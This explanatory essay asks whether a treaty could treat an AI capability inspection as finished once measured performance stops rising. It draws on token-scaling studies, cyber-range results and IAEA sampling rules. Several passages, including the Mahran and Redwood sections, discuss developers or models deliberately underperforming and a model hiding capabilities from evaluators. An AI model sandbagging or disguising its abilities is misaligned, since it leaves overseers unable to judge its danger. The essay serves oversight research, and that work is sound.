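# Could states agree that an AI evaluation is complete when the model's measured performance stops rising?

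## Why an inspection of an AI model needs an agreed end

An international agreement that limits dangerous AI capabilities would depend on inspections, in which people from outside the developer test what a model can do, and it would need a rule for when an inspection is finished. Suppose a treaty forbids any model that can break into well-defended computer networks on its own, and sets the limit at 20 successes on 40 simulated networks. Inspectors test one state's newest model for three weeks. It breaks into 11 networks, and they report that it complies. A rival state objects that the inspectors should have tried harder, because they gave the model too few tools and stopped its runs after an hour. The inspected state answers that three weeks was enough. The treaty doesn't specify how hard inspectors must try, so neither state can show that the other is wrong.

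An open-ended inspection ties up the inspected state's chips and engineers and keeps foreigners close to its secrets for as long as anyone can think of another thing to try. An inspection that stops too early may clear a dangerous model. If the parties agree beforehand on what counts as enough, they can at least settle whether the inspectors did the required work. One possible rule is that testing ends when an agreed amount of further effort, using agreed methods, no longer raises the model's measured performance.

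### What a test can and cannot establish

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. Testers give the model tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or planning a laboratory procedure, and score the results. The score matters in a treaty that sets a capability limit, which is the level of dangerous capability the treaty forbids or restricts. The testers would work for an inspectorate, an international body set up by the parties to the treaty.

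A model's score depends on the testers as well as on the model. A model that fails when given only a question may succeed when given a worked example, a place to run code, ten attempts instead of one, or a better scaffold (the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts). Testers can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples of the task. This work to bring out the most a model can do is called elicitation. Under-elicitation occurs when testers do too little of it and so report less capability than the model has.

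*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) lists several ways this can happen. Evaluators may lack resources or access. The technique that would have worked may not exist yet, in which case no inspection plan can include it. The developer may hold the model back on purpose, or the model may deliberately underperform. Only the lack of resources and access is plainly something a treaty could fix.

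It is easier to show that a model can do a task than that it cannot, because one success proves that it can, while a failure shows only that one method did not work. The capability that matters for a treaty is the highest score that any method could get from the model, since a government or a thief who later holds the model may use any method. Inspectors try only a small part of the possible methods, so their best score is a lower bound on that maximum.

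Successes can mislead too. The model may have seen the answers during training, or the scoring program may be faulty. But inspectors can test a suspicious success on new tasks and read the record of the run. They have nothing comparable to check after a failure, because the method that would have worked left no record.

Older inspection regimes often had an easier question to answer. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, an article for Uppsala University on what arms-control data might teach the designers of an AI treaty, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari observe that inspectors would have to ask whether a capability is dangerous rather than whether a substance is present. Some earlier inspection procedures never had to support that kind of judgement.

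### The proposed rule

If inspectors record the model's performance as they work, they can plot it against the effort they have spent, which gives a capability curve. In the invented case, the model might have broken into 7 networks by the end of the first week, 10 by the end of the second and 11 by the end of the third. A plateau is a stretch of the curve where more effort brings little or no gain. Researchers have measured some curves that level off and others that keep climbing, as the next section describes.

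A completion criterion is the agreed rule that determines when an inspection counts as finished. The version under examination here has three parts:

- The effort budget is the agreed amount of computation, staff time and calendar time to be spent on testing. The parties could count the computation in tokens, the units of text that a model reads or writes.
- The search axes are the kinds of change that testers must vary, such as prompts, tools, run length and fine-tuning.
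- The flatness threshold is the largest rate of further improvement that still counts as a plateau. The parties might say, for instance, that one more network for a doubling of effort is flat enough.

This rule is a proposal, and no treaty contains it. Each of its three parts prevents a problem that the other two would allow. Without a budget, a team could try two similar prompts in an afternoon, get the same score twice and declare a plateau. Without specified axes, it could use the whole budget rewording prompts and never give the model a tool. Without a threshold fixed in the treaty, the parties will argue over whether a rise from 10 networks to 11 counts as a plateau.

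With the rule in force, the parties can answer the rival state's complaint. The inspection is complete if tools and run length were among the agreed axes, the inspectors varied them as far as the budget required, and the gains had fallen below the threshold by the end. The rival may still be right about the model, because some method outside the plan might lift it past 20. The parties have agreed to stop without measuring the residual gain, which is the improvement that effort beyond the inspection's budget might still produce.

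Whether an inspection is complete is also a separate question from whether the model complies. A model that breaks into 20 networks on the first morning has crossed the limit, and the inspectors can report that without waiting for its performance to plateau. The plateau criterion matters only while the model stays below the limit. A plateau at 19 networks should still worry the parties more than a plateau at 5, although both inspections would be complete.

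### What else could end an inspection

The simplest alternative to waiting for measured performance to stop rising is to end the inspection after a fixed number of days. Anyone can check this limit, and the inspected state knows when the inspectors will leave. But the number of days is a poor measure of effort. Inspectors can do far more testing in fifteen days with a thousand chips and full access to the model than with ten chips and a slow connection, and the inspected state may control which they get.

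A fixed list of tests is better defined, because inspectors run every item and report the scores, and a second team can repeat the work. But the inspected state may prepare for the list. Harack (2026) warns in *AI Verification* that a party that knows the detailed content of the tests can "teach to the test" and pass while defeating their purpose. He therefore wants the verifier to be able to keep test content secret. Secrecy doesn't keep the list current, though. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that the inspection protocols of the Chemical Weapons Convention date from 1997 and largely still hold, while AI capabilities move in cycles of 6 to 24 months. A list that took two years to negotiate could therefore be out of date when it entered into force.

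The parties could instead trust the inspectors' judgement, and one draft treaty article leaves the methods to an inspectorate. This would let good testers follow leads that no negotiator foresaw. Treaties have given international staff this sort of authority before. In a dataset of 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties, Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that multilateral treaties use inspectors from an international institution in 47.4 percent of cases, against 4.9 percent for bilateral ones. They argue that states find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political.

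Relying on judgement requires skilled inspectors, however, and pay figures in the same article suggest they would be hard to hire. Inspectors at the nuclear and chemical weapons agencies earn about $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at the leading AI developers may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate that cannot hire the best testers will have trouble defending an unsupported statement that its staff tried hard enough. Rival states have mostly inspected each other directly, so in a treaty between two rivals the statement would come from the other side's employees.

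The plateau rule borrows from all of these. Its budget works like a deadline that also limits computation and staff. Its axes are a list of kinds of method, which should go out of date more slowly than a list of particular tests. Inspectors still choose what to try along each axis. The rule adds a stopping point that depends on whether the model's measured performance is still rising. If it is still rising when the budget runs out, the inspection is visibly unfinished, whereas a deadline or a test list would have closed it. The rule is more complex than the others, and it can mislead in a new way if performance levels off because the inspectors' methods were all poor.

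### An authentic result may not be a thorough one

Proposals for verifying AI agreements have so far mostly addressed chips and training runs. Scher and Thiergart work through three policy goals, only one of which concerns evaluations. The other two are locating AI chips and confirming that known chips are not carrying out a large training run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem into four tasks: checking that declared models and outputs were produced as claimed, checking evaluation results, accounting for the use of known data centres, and ruling out hidden ones. The six layers of verification it proposes rely on chips, devices attached to chips, and people (whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence).

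Inspectors checking how chips were used can tell when to stop, at least in principle, because they know how much computation the chips could have performed. In what Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, a data centre's operator declares what its chips did, and inspectors verify as much of that as they can. They subtract the verified use from the total and can stop once the remainder is too small for a forbidden training run. Inspectors evaluating a model have no such total, because nobody knows how much capability is left to find.

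These proposals mainly offer evaluations a means of authentication. One design uses a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a chip that is meant to keep the machine's owner from reading or altering what runs inside. The parties approve the test code and run it there with the model. The chip computes a hash, a short fingerprint, of the model's weights (the numbers set by training) and its code, and signs the hash with a private key. An inspector compares this hash with that of the model the state has deployed. If the two match, the inspectors tested the deployed model and not a weaker substitute.

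The hardware is not yet good enough for rival great powers. Harack thinks that confidential computing, the commercial form of this technology, is probably enough for work of low or medium sensitivity, but he would not count on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. Still, Scher and Thiergart call the security problems mostly narrow and technical, but they treat making evaluations effective as a long-term scientific undertaking.

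An inspection needs both proof of what was tested and thorough testing. In the invented case, the strongest cryptography could prove that this exact model broke into 11 of 40 networks under this exact test code. The rival state could accept that proof and still object to the tools and the one-hour runs. Thorough testing of a substitute model would be just as useless. Baker and colleagues make a related point. They write that even if a verifier can establish that a model scores below some value on a particular risk evaluation, it takes a separate analysis to determine whether a rule requiring such a score meets the policy concern behind it.

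Scher and Thiergart list "proof of sufficient capability elicitation" as desirable for a verification regime. Such proof would hold even if the developer or the model were deliberately underperforming, but they add that it may be impossible for sufficiently advanced systems. According to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's 2026 *Summary* of their work, capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, though evaluations might catch up if an agreement slowed AI progress. A completion criterion sets the amount of evidence that the parties will accept in place of proof.

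### The political position in late 2026

No treaty requires inspections of this kind, and the two leading AI powers have only begun to talk. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, he and Donald Trump agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI in November. According to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026), these steps have no enforcement or verification mechanism and amount to confidence-building rather than arms control. Inspectors who test a model for three weeks need extensive access to it, but Trump said that the United States was well ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

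Before the leaders met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before release, according to Business Standard's *US, China must stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation, rivalry* (2026). This is the most relevant of the two governments' announcements, because states that compare testing methods might also compare views on how much testing is enough. After the meeting, Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" on AI, a change from his earlier resistance. WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of what the guardrails would contain or when the two governments would negotiate them.

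Bessent also described an understanding that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement from the talks mentions it, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* noted that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Shortly before Shenzhen, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

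The problem of deciding when an evaluation is complete may arise sooner within the United States, on a smaller scale, than between states. On September 29 Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary commitment. Each company is to monitor its models with internal controls, have an internal team check those controls, bring in an independent external auditor, and have a board committee oversee the whole process. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* notes that the accord has no legal force and sets no detailed technical standard for what an auditor must test.

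CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that, at a meeting with the administration on December 3, the companies agreed to hire the auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. The auditors' task is to judge whether a company's controls and monitoring work, which is narrower than measuring everything a model can do. They will still have to decide when they have looked hard enough, and so far the accord leaves that decision to them and the companies that hire them.

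## What a levelling curve proves about a model, and what it does not

When a model's measured performance stops rising, testers have learned that more effort with one testing method no longer improves results on one set of tasks, within the amount of effort they spent. The model may still do better under another method, and recent experiments include several cases where it did. Most of these experiments vary only one kind of effort, the number of tokens a model may use in a run, because testers can count tokens exactly and raise the limit without inventing a new technique.

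The broadest set of curves comes from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks (standard sets of scored tasks) and let each run use far more tokens than published tests usually allow.

### How AISI measured the curves

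The main experiment covered six models released between May 2025 and March 2026, three from Anthropic and three from OpenAI, on five benchmarks. Each model did ten runs of every task. In five runs it was told after each answer whether the answer was correct, and in the other five it received only a neutral acknowledgement. The analysis also included AISI's earlier results on two cybersecurity benchmarks, with five runs per task. Ten models attempted 71 capture-the-flag tasks, which are self-contained security exercises, and five attempted The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network.

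All runs in the main experiment used the same simple scaffold. When a run grew too long for the model to process at once, the scaffold replaced the earlier part with a summary. A model could submit up to 999 answers, but the run ended early if another model judged that three or more answers in a row meant the same thing.

Each curve shows the average credit that runs had earned by a given number of tokens. A run gets all its credit when the model first submits its best answer, and keeps it from then on, so the curve cannot fall even when a model replaces a right answer with a wrong one. This scoring method suits a treaty concerned with the most a model can do, although a real user would still have to recognise the right answer among several.

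To judge whether a curve had levelled off, McFadyen and colleagues measured its slope over the last doubling of the budget:

g = [y(cap) − y(cap/2)] / log10(2)

Here y(cap) is the score at the token limit, in percentage points, and y(cap/2) is the score at half that limit. Dividing by log10(2), about 0.301, converts the gain from a doubling into the gain from a tenfold increase at the same rate. If a model scores 40 percent at 5 million tokens and 41 percent at 10 million, g is 1/0.301, or about 3.3 points per tenfold increase. The researchers call growth weak when g is below 1, or less than about 0.3 points over the last doubling. With 100 tasks and five runs each, that is at most one extra success in 500 runs, so chance alone can determine whether growth is classed as weak.

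This cut-off is a strict convention. A treaty that accepted one more network out of 40 for a doubling of effort, as in the earlier example, would allow a g of about 8.3. The researchers use the cut-off to describe curves and did not derive it from any estimate of danger.

In the results table, the usual budget is the most that published tests typically allow per run, and the gain is the average improvement between that budget and AISI's limit.

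| Benchmark | Tasks | Usual budget (tokens) | AISI's limit (tokens) | Gain (points) | Curves at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (work at a computer's command line) | 86 | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | All six models still rising |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 100 | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | Mixed, with no clear pattern |
| FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | The two oldest models level off early, while later ones mostly keep improving for longer |
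| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | Four or five of six level off, depending on feedback |
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | All six level off within the usual budget |
| Capture-the-flag tasks | 71 | not compared | 50 million | not compared | All ten models still rising |
| The Last Ones | 1 | not compared | 100 million | not compared | Three of five models still rising |

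A small gain doesn't always mean a flat curve. Scores on TerminalBench rose by only 1.3 points beyond the usual budget, but AISI's limit was only 37 percent above that budget. That is a rate of about 9 points per tenfold increase. On HealthBench, the average score rose by only 0.3 points even though the budget grew by a factor of 625. Inspectors who reported the gains without the budgets would make the two curves look much more alike than they are.

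### Why some scores level off

More tokens seem to help most when a model can check its own work. In a capture-the-flag task or at a command line, the model can try something, see that it failed and try again. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this research, suggests that gains may be weaker where feedback is absent, delayed or noisy. HealthBench is one such case, because the model writes medical advice without tools and cannot test whether the advice works.

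The HealthBench curves are also flat partly because of AISI's procedure. According to McFadyen and colleagues, at least 99.5 percent of HealthBench runs ended because the model was repeating itself, and almost none used the full 10 million tokens. A run that has ended keeps its score, so its curve stays level from there to the limit even though the model didn't use the remaining tokens.

The same models did much better when the researchers divided the token budget among ten shorter runs instead of using it all on one long run. The average share of HealthBench tasks solved rose from 50.1 percent to 78.4 percent, with a task counted as solved if the best answer reached the median score. Inspectors who varied only the length of runs could have reported a plateau in good faith and missed this gain.

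Some of the gain may come from the grading. HealthBench relies on an AI model to mark answers, and its marks were noisy. McFadyen and colleagues argue that errors in both directions cancel out. That works for an average, but taking the best of ten marks favours those that were too high by mistake. Their result on Humanity's Last Exam is more secure. The split into ten runs raised the share of questions solved on that test from 41.7 to 60.6 percent, and a check with two stronger graders found that one of 2,186 incorrect answers had been accepted.

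Feedback also affected where the curves levelled off. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated answers raised scores by 25.2 points when the model was told whether each answer was right, and by 9.3 points when it was not. The curve for Anthropic's Opus 4 levelled off before 5 million tokens without this feedback, but was still rising at the limit with it. Parties to a treaty could therefore have equally sound data and disagree about whether Opus 4 had reached a plateau. McFadyen and colleagues think this feedback is most realistic where a user would already have a way to check answers, as with code that either runs or fails, and less realistic for open-ended expert reasoning.

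No single way of using tokens was best for every model. On FrontierMath, ten short runs produced lower scores than one long run for three of the newer models, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. Published tests often don't report such choices. Of 61 sources the researchers surveyed, 42 did not report a token limit and 28 did not report how many answers a model could submit.

### Newer models benefit from larger budgets

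AISI had already found signs of this problem in cybersecurity. In March 2026 it published *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on joint work with Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI systems. The two organisations tested models released in or before November 2025 on some of their private tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns (steps by the model).

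Models solved about 8 percent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models improved more than older ones at the larger budgets. Previously, AISI explains, extra budget had rarely changed results because many models levelled off quickly after losing track of what they had done or failing to recover from mistakes. The models released in November could make productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. The samples were large enough to show this effect but too small to estimate success rates precisely, and AISI warns that its curves and plateaus could shift with more data.

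AISI also found that each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the score. On such a curve, going from 25 million to 50 million tokens raises the score about as much as going from 1 million to 2 million. The curve appears to flatten when plotted against tokens on a linear scale, although it has no plateau. This is why the slope formula compares doublings. If a treaty defined flatness as a small gain per extra million tokens, almost every such curve would count as flat at a large enough budget.

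A token budget that was large enough for one model may be too small for its successor. AISI estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the model succeeds 80 percent of the time. For the best models on its capture-the-flag tasks, increasing the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens raised this estimate from about 2 hours to 14. AISI is now trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether more computation still increases the range of tasks a model can solve. This is the closest existing practice to a plateau criterion, though AISI's aim is good measurement, not treaty enforcement.

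### A worked case of a false plateau

A plateau is false when the test set-up or the choice of methods causes it and the model could go further. A clear example is The Last Ones, a simulated attack that AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model that AISI tested completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

Suppose that inspectors had set a limit of 20 million tokens and counted only complete attacks. Every model would have scored zero at both 10 million and 20 million tokens. The slope formula would have given exactly 0, which satisfies any flatness threshold the parties could choose. The curve would have been perfectly level even for a model that could complete the attack with more tokens. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model finished the whole range in 3 of 10 attempts with a limit of 100 million tokens.

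A score that counts only completed attacks can stay flat while a score that credits each step rises. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on a 32-step range. The best single run reached step 22. No model finished the range, so all seven stayed at zero when scored on completion. When scored by steps completed, performance rose steadily up to 100 million tokens, with no plateau. The best of the seven, Opus 4.6, averaged 9.8 steps at 10 million tokens, and AISI later reported an average of 16 at 100 million, a gain of about 19 percentage points in the share of steps completed.

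Nobody has shown that Opus 4.6 would finish the range with even more tokens. But inspectors could have seen from the milestone score that the model was still making progress, which they could not have seen from the count of complete attacks. A score of zero gives almost no information about whether a model is improving as it gets more tokens, so a treaty with a plateau rule needs a measure on which even weak models can score above zero.

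Milestones can also understate a model's abilities, because they come in a fixed order and a model stuck at one can't show what it could do after it. Mythos Preview at first failed AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which simulates an industrial control system. AISI noted that the model had got stuck on the ordinary computing part of the exercise, so its failure did not necessarily show weakness with industrial systems. A newer version of the same model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts and The Last Ones in 6 of 10, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

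Even experts at the same institute can describe the top of a curve differently. Based on five runs, McFadyen and colleagues classed the newer version of Mythos Preview as having levelled off on The Last Ones, at a high but incomplete average. When AISI announced that version's results, it said that performance on the ranges would probably still improve beyond 100 million tokens, especially for recent models. These statements don't strictly conflict, because the first applies a numerical rule to the measured part of the curve and the second is a forecast, but a state that wanted to keep an inspection open would still quote the forecast.

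### Other ways to get a false plateau

Like a token limit, a time limit can make a model look less capable than it is. *AutoDataBench* (2026) tests whether AI agents can write training tasks of suitable difficulty for another model. The agents' low scores after 45 minutes could have reflected a lack of ability or a lack of time. With 180 minutes, the average score of one agent, Kimi K3, rose from 0.184 to 0.541. The extra time let it try its drafts on the other model and adjust them. Inspectors who kept the 45-minute limit might never have discovered this improvement, even if they had spent a month rewording the prompt.

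Scores can also level off because testers have put all their effort into one method. *Interaction Scaling* (2026) compared several ways of using the same number of tokens on 15 hard programming tasks with Anthropic's Sonnet 4. One method drew many independent answers and counted a task as solved if any was right. Its success rate was 80.0 percent with 1,000 tokens and 77.8 percent with 5,000, a difference that could be due to chance. Another method, which let the model revise its work in response to feedback, rose from 57.8 percent with 1,000 tokens to 93.3 percent with 5,000 and close to 100 percent with 20,000. Testers who compared the two only at 1,000 tokens would have picked the method that did not improve. The experiment is small, but it shows why inspectors should not choose their main method from a trial with few tokens and then follow only that method's curve.

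Finally, a curve can level off because the model has reached 100 percent on the test, even if it could solve harder tasks. AISI reports that Mythos Preview solved all six of the longest tasks in its narrow cyber suite on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Without that limit, success rates on the suite were so high that AISI could no longer calculate a time horizon. Parties would need to treat such a plateau as a failed measurement and replace the tasks, unless the capability limit was so low that the model had already crossed it.

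### Evidence that extra effort can stop paying

Larger token budgets do not always help. In November 2025, METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on software and AI research tasks. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget up to then, but found only a modest benefit beyond 5 million. It concluded that the models it had tested were unlikely to gain from even larger budgets. METR estimated that the model would succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person 2 hours and 42 minutes, with a plausible range from 75 minutes to 5 hours and 50 minutes.

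METR based its conclusion on more than the token curve. It tried two other scaffolds, including OpenAI's own, and both seemed to do worse than its standard one, though it could not run them on exactly the same tasks. It also read failed runs and found seven faulty tasks. Leaving them out raised the estimate to 3 hours and 28 minutes. Finally, it set the model two projects that would take a programmer more than 20 hours, and the model failed all five attempts at each. These checks make it more believable that the plateau reflected the model's own limits. Some of the curves rose at the very end because the scaffold reminded the model to submit its work when its tokens were nearly gone. Under a flatness rule that covers only the last part of the budget, such a rise could be miscounted as continuing progress.

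For a treaty, the weak point is the information METR had to take on trust. OpenAI assured it that nobody had artificially suppressed relevant capabilities in the model, and that the company had shared any techniques or internal tools known to improve performance drastically. METR says it assumed these assurances were true and did not verify them. It also worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published report. A cooperative company and an independent tester can work on that basis, but a state inspecting a rival would have no reason to believe the same assurances.

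Task length may explain the apparent conflict between METR's result and AISI's. AISI compared its cyber tasks with METR's software tasks and found that, in both, the tokens an agent needs grow roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task takes millions, and a week's work would take billions. If most tasks in a suite would take a person a few hours or less, a budget of 5 million tokens may be enough for nearly every task there that the model can solve. METR acknowledged that it had very few tasks longer than 20 hours, so its curve is good evidence about tasks like those in its suite but weaker evidence about work lasting several days.

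In *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, written during a fellowship at MIRI, Ruiloba Portilla (2026) gathered public results on four benchmarks of mathematics, science and other difficult questions. He grouped the models by half-year of release and sorted their results by the number of tokens used. In every period, scores eventually levelled off or fell as token use rose. On most of the benchmarks, this happened at larger token budgets for models released later.

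That supports the idea that plateaus are common and that a treaty's budget would need regular revision. It is weaker evidence about any particular model. Each point on Ruiloba Portilla's curves averages up to ten of the best-scoring models in a band of token use, so neighbouring points may come from different models. A curve like this can flatten because the models that use the most tokens are not the best ones. He also notes that the data leave out repeated sampling, which greatly raised scores on HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam. His benchmarks consist largely of questions with short answers, where a plateau is more likely than in the open-ended cyber tasks that might matter most for a treaty.

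### Three claims that a plateau might support

People who cite a plateau may have any of these claims in mind:

- This method has levelled off. More of the same effort brought little gain on these tasks, up to the limit of the budget.
- All known methods have levelled off. No technique that testers know about, alone or in combination, would bring more than a small gain.
- The model can do no more. No technique that anyone could devise would bring more than a small gain.

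Testers can directly observe only that this method has levelled off, by comparing its scores at half the budget and at the full budget. A plateau does not show what the same method would do with more effort. The Last Ones, for example, would have shown a level line at 20 million tokens and successes later.

Testers cannot try every combination of known methods, so to claim that all of them have levelled off, they must extrapolate from the ones they tried. For example, five settings on each of four search axes make 625 combinations, each with its own curve. McFadyen and colleagues used one scaffold and deliberately simple techniques, and they describe their results as a conservative lower bound on what such methods can achieve. METR tried three scaffolds and relied on what OpenAI told it about the rest.

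Inspectors cannot prove the claim, but they can gather evidence for or against it. If very different methods all level off near the same score, an untried combination is less likely to do much better. If the methods level off at widely different scores, as in *Interaction Scaling*, the inspectors have good reason to keep looking. States would also struggle to agree on which methods are "known", because the inspected state's engineers may have unpublished techniques, and the rival's engineers may have others they would rather not reveal to an international inspectorate.

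Testing cannot establish that a model can do no more, since someone may yet invent a better technique. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) adds a theoretical reason. It represents an evaluator by the differences between inputs that the evaluator can perceive. A model that perceives all of those differences and more can answer as if it perceived only what the evaluator does, and the evaluator will see nothing wrong. A model that perceives less cannot hide this from exhaustive testing. Passing the test therefore shows that a model perceives at least as much as the evaluator, but not that it perceives no more. According to Mahran, harder testing by the same evaluator doesn't expose a model that hides what else it perceives, although a more perceptive evaluator might.

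The proof covers a worst case. It concerns whether a model can tell inputs apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for performing a task, and it leaves open whether a real model could compute the disguise. Mahran's paper is also a recent preprint by a single author. Still, it explains precisely why a plateau alone cannot serve as an upper bound. Treating it as one requires an assumption about the model's cooperation, and the curve provides no evidence for that assumption.

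### What a user could extract and what the model might do by itself

Treaty parties may only need to know what certain people could get a model to do, rather than the most it could ever do. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* draws a similar distinction between two purposes of testing. Human-bounding elicitation estimates how dangerous a model could become if a person prompts it, builds tools for it or trains it further. Generalization-bounding elicitation estimates what the model might do by itself if something in real use triggered behaviour that never appeared in testing.

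A plateau is most useful for the first purpose. The testers stand in for the people the treaty is meant to guard against, and the result holds if the testers are at least as skilled and well supplied as those people. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives the example of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The contractors would probably outnumber the terrorists and each be more skilled. But they would not outmatch everyone who develops and publishes new techniques, so the comparison holds only for a while, and the tests need repeating as techniques improve.

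According to AISI, a run at its limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Inspectors must pay for such runs on many tasks, but an attacker with one target does not have to. If a curve is still rising at a limit that costs $10 to reach, the test has not established the most that an ordinary criminal could get from the model, let alone an intelligence service. Extra money spent in the same way should bring the attacker little if the curve levelled off well before the limit, but the attacker could still spend it on another method, such as fine-tuning, which neither AISI's curves nor METR's token curve measured.

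It is harder to bound what the model might do by itself, because even with skilled testers, a model that deliberately underperforms can produce a curve as level as that of a model at its limit. Redwood Research describes two ways to deal with this. Developers can argue from other evidence that the model is unlikely to be holding back, for instance because it is not yet capable of doing so reliably. Or they can fine-tune it on the dangerous task and show that the training would have removed any underperformance. Under a treaty aimed only at misuse, inspectors could therefore compare their effort with that of a named class of users, such as criminal groups or foreign governments. If the treaty also aims to prevent dangerous behaviour by the model itself, inspectors would need this further evidence before giving a plateau any weight.

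## Arms-control inspections that end at a fixed effort or a numerical goal

Treaty parties cannot work out from a capability curve how much testing to accept as enough. Arms-control negotiators have faced the same choice, and several times they settled it with a number: a required probability of detecting a violation, a limit in hours or days, a set number of visits per year, or a ceiling on a measured quantity. Drafters of a rule that ends testing when performance plateaus could borrow from each of these. They could not adopt any of them unchanged, mainly because earlier inspectors searched a fixed stock of objects or area of land, while testers of an AI model search through methods, and nobody has a complete list of those.

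### How nuclear inspectors decide how many items to check

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civilian nuclear plants to check that states do not divert material to weapons. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, it carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities. It cannot measure every container, so it aims to detect the diversion of a specified amount of material within a specified time and with a specified probability.

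At a given plant, nuclear inspectors try to do enough to conclude that nobody has removed a "significant quantity" of material during the accounting period. The IAEA's *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) defines this as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, after allowing for losses in manufacture. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction.

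The timeliness goal sets how soon inspectors should notice a sudden theft. The 2001 edition of the IAEA glossary gives one month for separated plutonium and fresh highly enriched uranium, three months for the same materials in used reactor fuel, and one year for material that needs more processing, such as low-enriched uranium. The agency based these goals on estimates of how long a state would need to turn each material into metal parts for a bomb, but did not follow them exactly. Plutonium that is already metal would take only 7 to 10 days, well under the one-month goal. To match that estimate, inspectors would have to visit stores of this metal about once a week.

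The probability is the chance that inspectors will detect the loss of a significant quantity if it has happened. The agency's usual levels are 20 percent (low), 50 percent (medium) and 90 percent (high). Inspectors turn the chosen level into a number of items to check with this formula, rounding the result up:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

Here n is the number of items to check, N is the number in the store, and β is the chance the agency accepts of missing the theft. D is the smallest number of items a state would have to empty or falsify to get a significant quantity.

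Suppose a store holds 200 cans with 1 kilogram of plutonium in each. A state that wanted 8 kilograms would have to falsify 8 cans, so D is 8. For a 90 percent chance of detection, β is 0.1, and the formula gives 200 × (1 − 0.1^(1/8)), or 50.02. Inspectors therefore check 51 cans, chosen at random. If they check about a quarter of the cans, each falsified can has about a 75 percent chance of being missed, so the chance of missing all eight is about 0.75^8, or 0.10.

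The formula can also be used to calculate how much checking other levels of assurance would require. In the same store, inspectors would check 6 cans for a 20 percent chance of detection, 17 for 50 percent and 88 for 99 percent. The agency, not the formula, decides which level is enough.

The result depends on several simplifications. *An innovative training course on sampling plans using virtual reality*, which describes teaching for safeguards inspectors, lists equal diversion and constant mass among the basic assumptions. The formula also assumes that checking a falsified can always exposes it. If the instrument misses half of the falsified cans it measures, checking 51 cans gives about a 66 percent chance of detection, not 90 percent. The IAEA acknowledges that, for this reason, the probability inspectors achieve may be lower than the chosen level.

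### Why the same formula cannot set the amount of elicitation

The figure of 51 cans is credible because inspectors know both N and D. The operator declares 200 cans, which the inspectors can count. They calculate that D is 8 from the weight of plutonium in each can and the significant quantity. Testers know neither number when they assess whether some method would take a model past a capability limit.

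In the earlier example, four search axes with five settings each make 625 combinations. If exactly one combination would take the model past the limit, inspectors choosing at random would have to try 563 of them for a 90 percent chance of finding it. If ten combinations would do so, 129 trials would be enough. Nobody knows before testing how many such combinations exist, if any, so the parties cannot calculate how many trials they need to reach a target probability.

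Even with 563 elicitation trials, a 90 percent chance of detection would apply only to the combinations on the testers' own list, whereas in a plutonium store it applies to all the declared plutonium. Adding a fifth axis with five settings would raise the number of combinations to 3,125.

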